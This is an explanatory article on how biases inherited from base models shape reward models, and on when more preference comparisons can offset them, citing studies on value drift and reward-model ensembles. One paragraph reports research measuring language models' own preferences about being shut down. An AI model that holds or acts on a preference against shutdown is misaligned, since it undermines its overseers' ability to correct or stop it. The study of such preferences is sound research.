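One-word answers let researchers search a whole vocabulary, but reward models learn mostly from longer answers. The difference inherited from the base model may be larger on one-word answers than on ordinary advice, because the preference comparisons provide less information about one-word answers. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues did find similar patterns when they searched for high-scoring answers several tokens long, though this was mainly a qualitative check.

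In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) used five question formats to measure language models' own preferences about matters such as being shut down. About 88 per cent of the variance that distinguished the models depended on the combination of model, outcome and format, and only 12 per cent would remain if the format changed. The research project was short and didn't study reward models, but it suggests that a lean towards "love" in one format may not predict much about the lean in another.

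Benchmarks can hide important differences between reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that a reward model's benchmark rank predicted its accuracy on social questions but not its gender or occupational bias. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward model copies had nearly equal accuracy but picked different answers. Training a chatbot on one reward model's scores increased such disagreements because it moved the chatbot towards answers unlike those in the preference comparisons.

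### When more comparisons help

What a designer should want from more data depends on whether pretraining counts as description language or as evidence. If the base model holds sound evidence about the people whose preferences are being learned, the designer should keep it, and good comparisons will add to it. If the base model holds accidental biases, or evidence about other people, the comparisons have to outweigh them. The claim that enough data overrides the effect of the description language has to hold in this second case, and the result for Llama and Gemma gives it some support.

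What a model learns about a disputed value depends on how many comparisons bear on it. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined two popular preference datasets and found that the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances on contested topics and differed mostly in style. Training language models on them barely changed the models' stances. The researchers then wrote 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With these pairs, a method that trains directly on the comparisons strongly reinforced a stance the model already leaned towards. When the researchers reversed the labels, the same method moved the model partway towards the opposite stance. PPO still changed the model's stances very little, because it penalised the model for moving away from its starting point.

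Suppose two base models start 10 bits apart on whether people value agency over communion, and each relevant comparison supplies half a bit of evidence. Twenty relevant comparisons would offset the difference. If only one comparison in 5,000 is relevant, that takes 100,000 comparisons in total, and if none are relevant, no number is enough. These figures are invented, and real training is only roughly Bayesian, but a shortage of relevant comparisons could explain why the gap in the Skywork run stopped narrowing while training continued.

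Averaging several reward models can reduce the errors that differ between them by chance. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than averaging those from a single run. Averaging didn't remove errors that all the runs shared, and it can't show which base model is right about people's preferences when two model families disagree.

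Anna's grocery program would have the same shortage if it learned from pairs of meal suggestions that differed only in how friendly they sounded. Another 100,000 such pairs would teach it more about friendliness, but a few hundred pairs comparing a pleasant meal with a healthy one would do more to offset its base model's bias towards cake or fruit.
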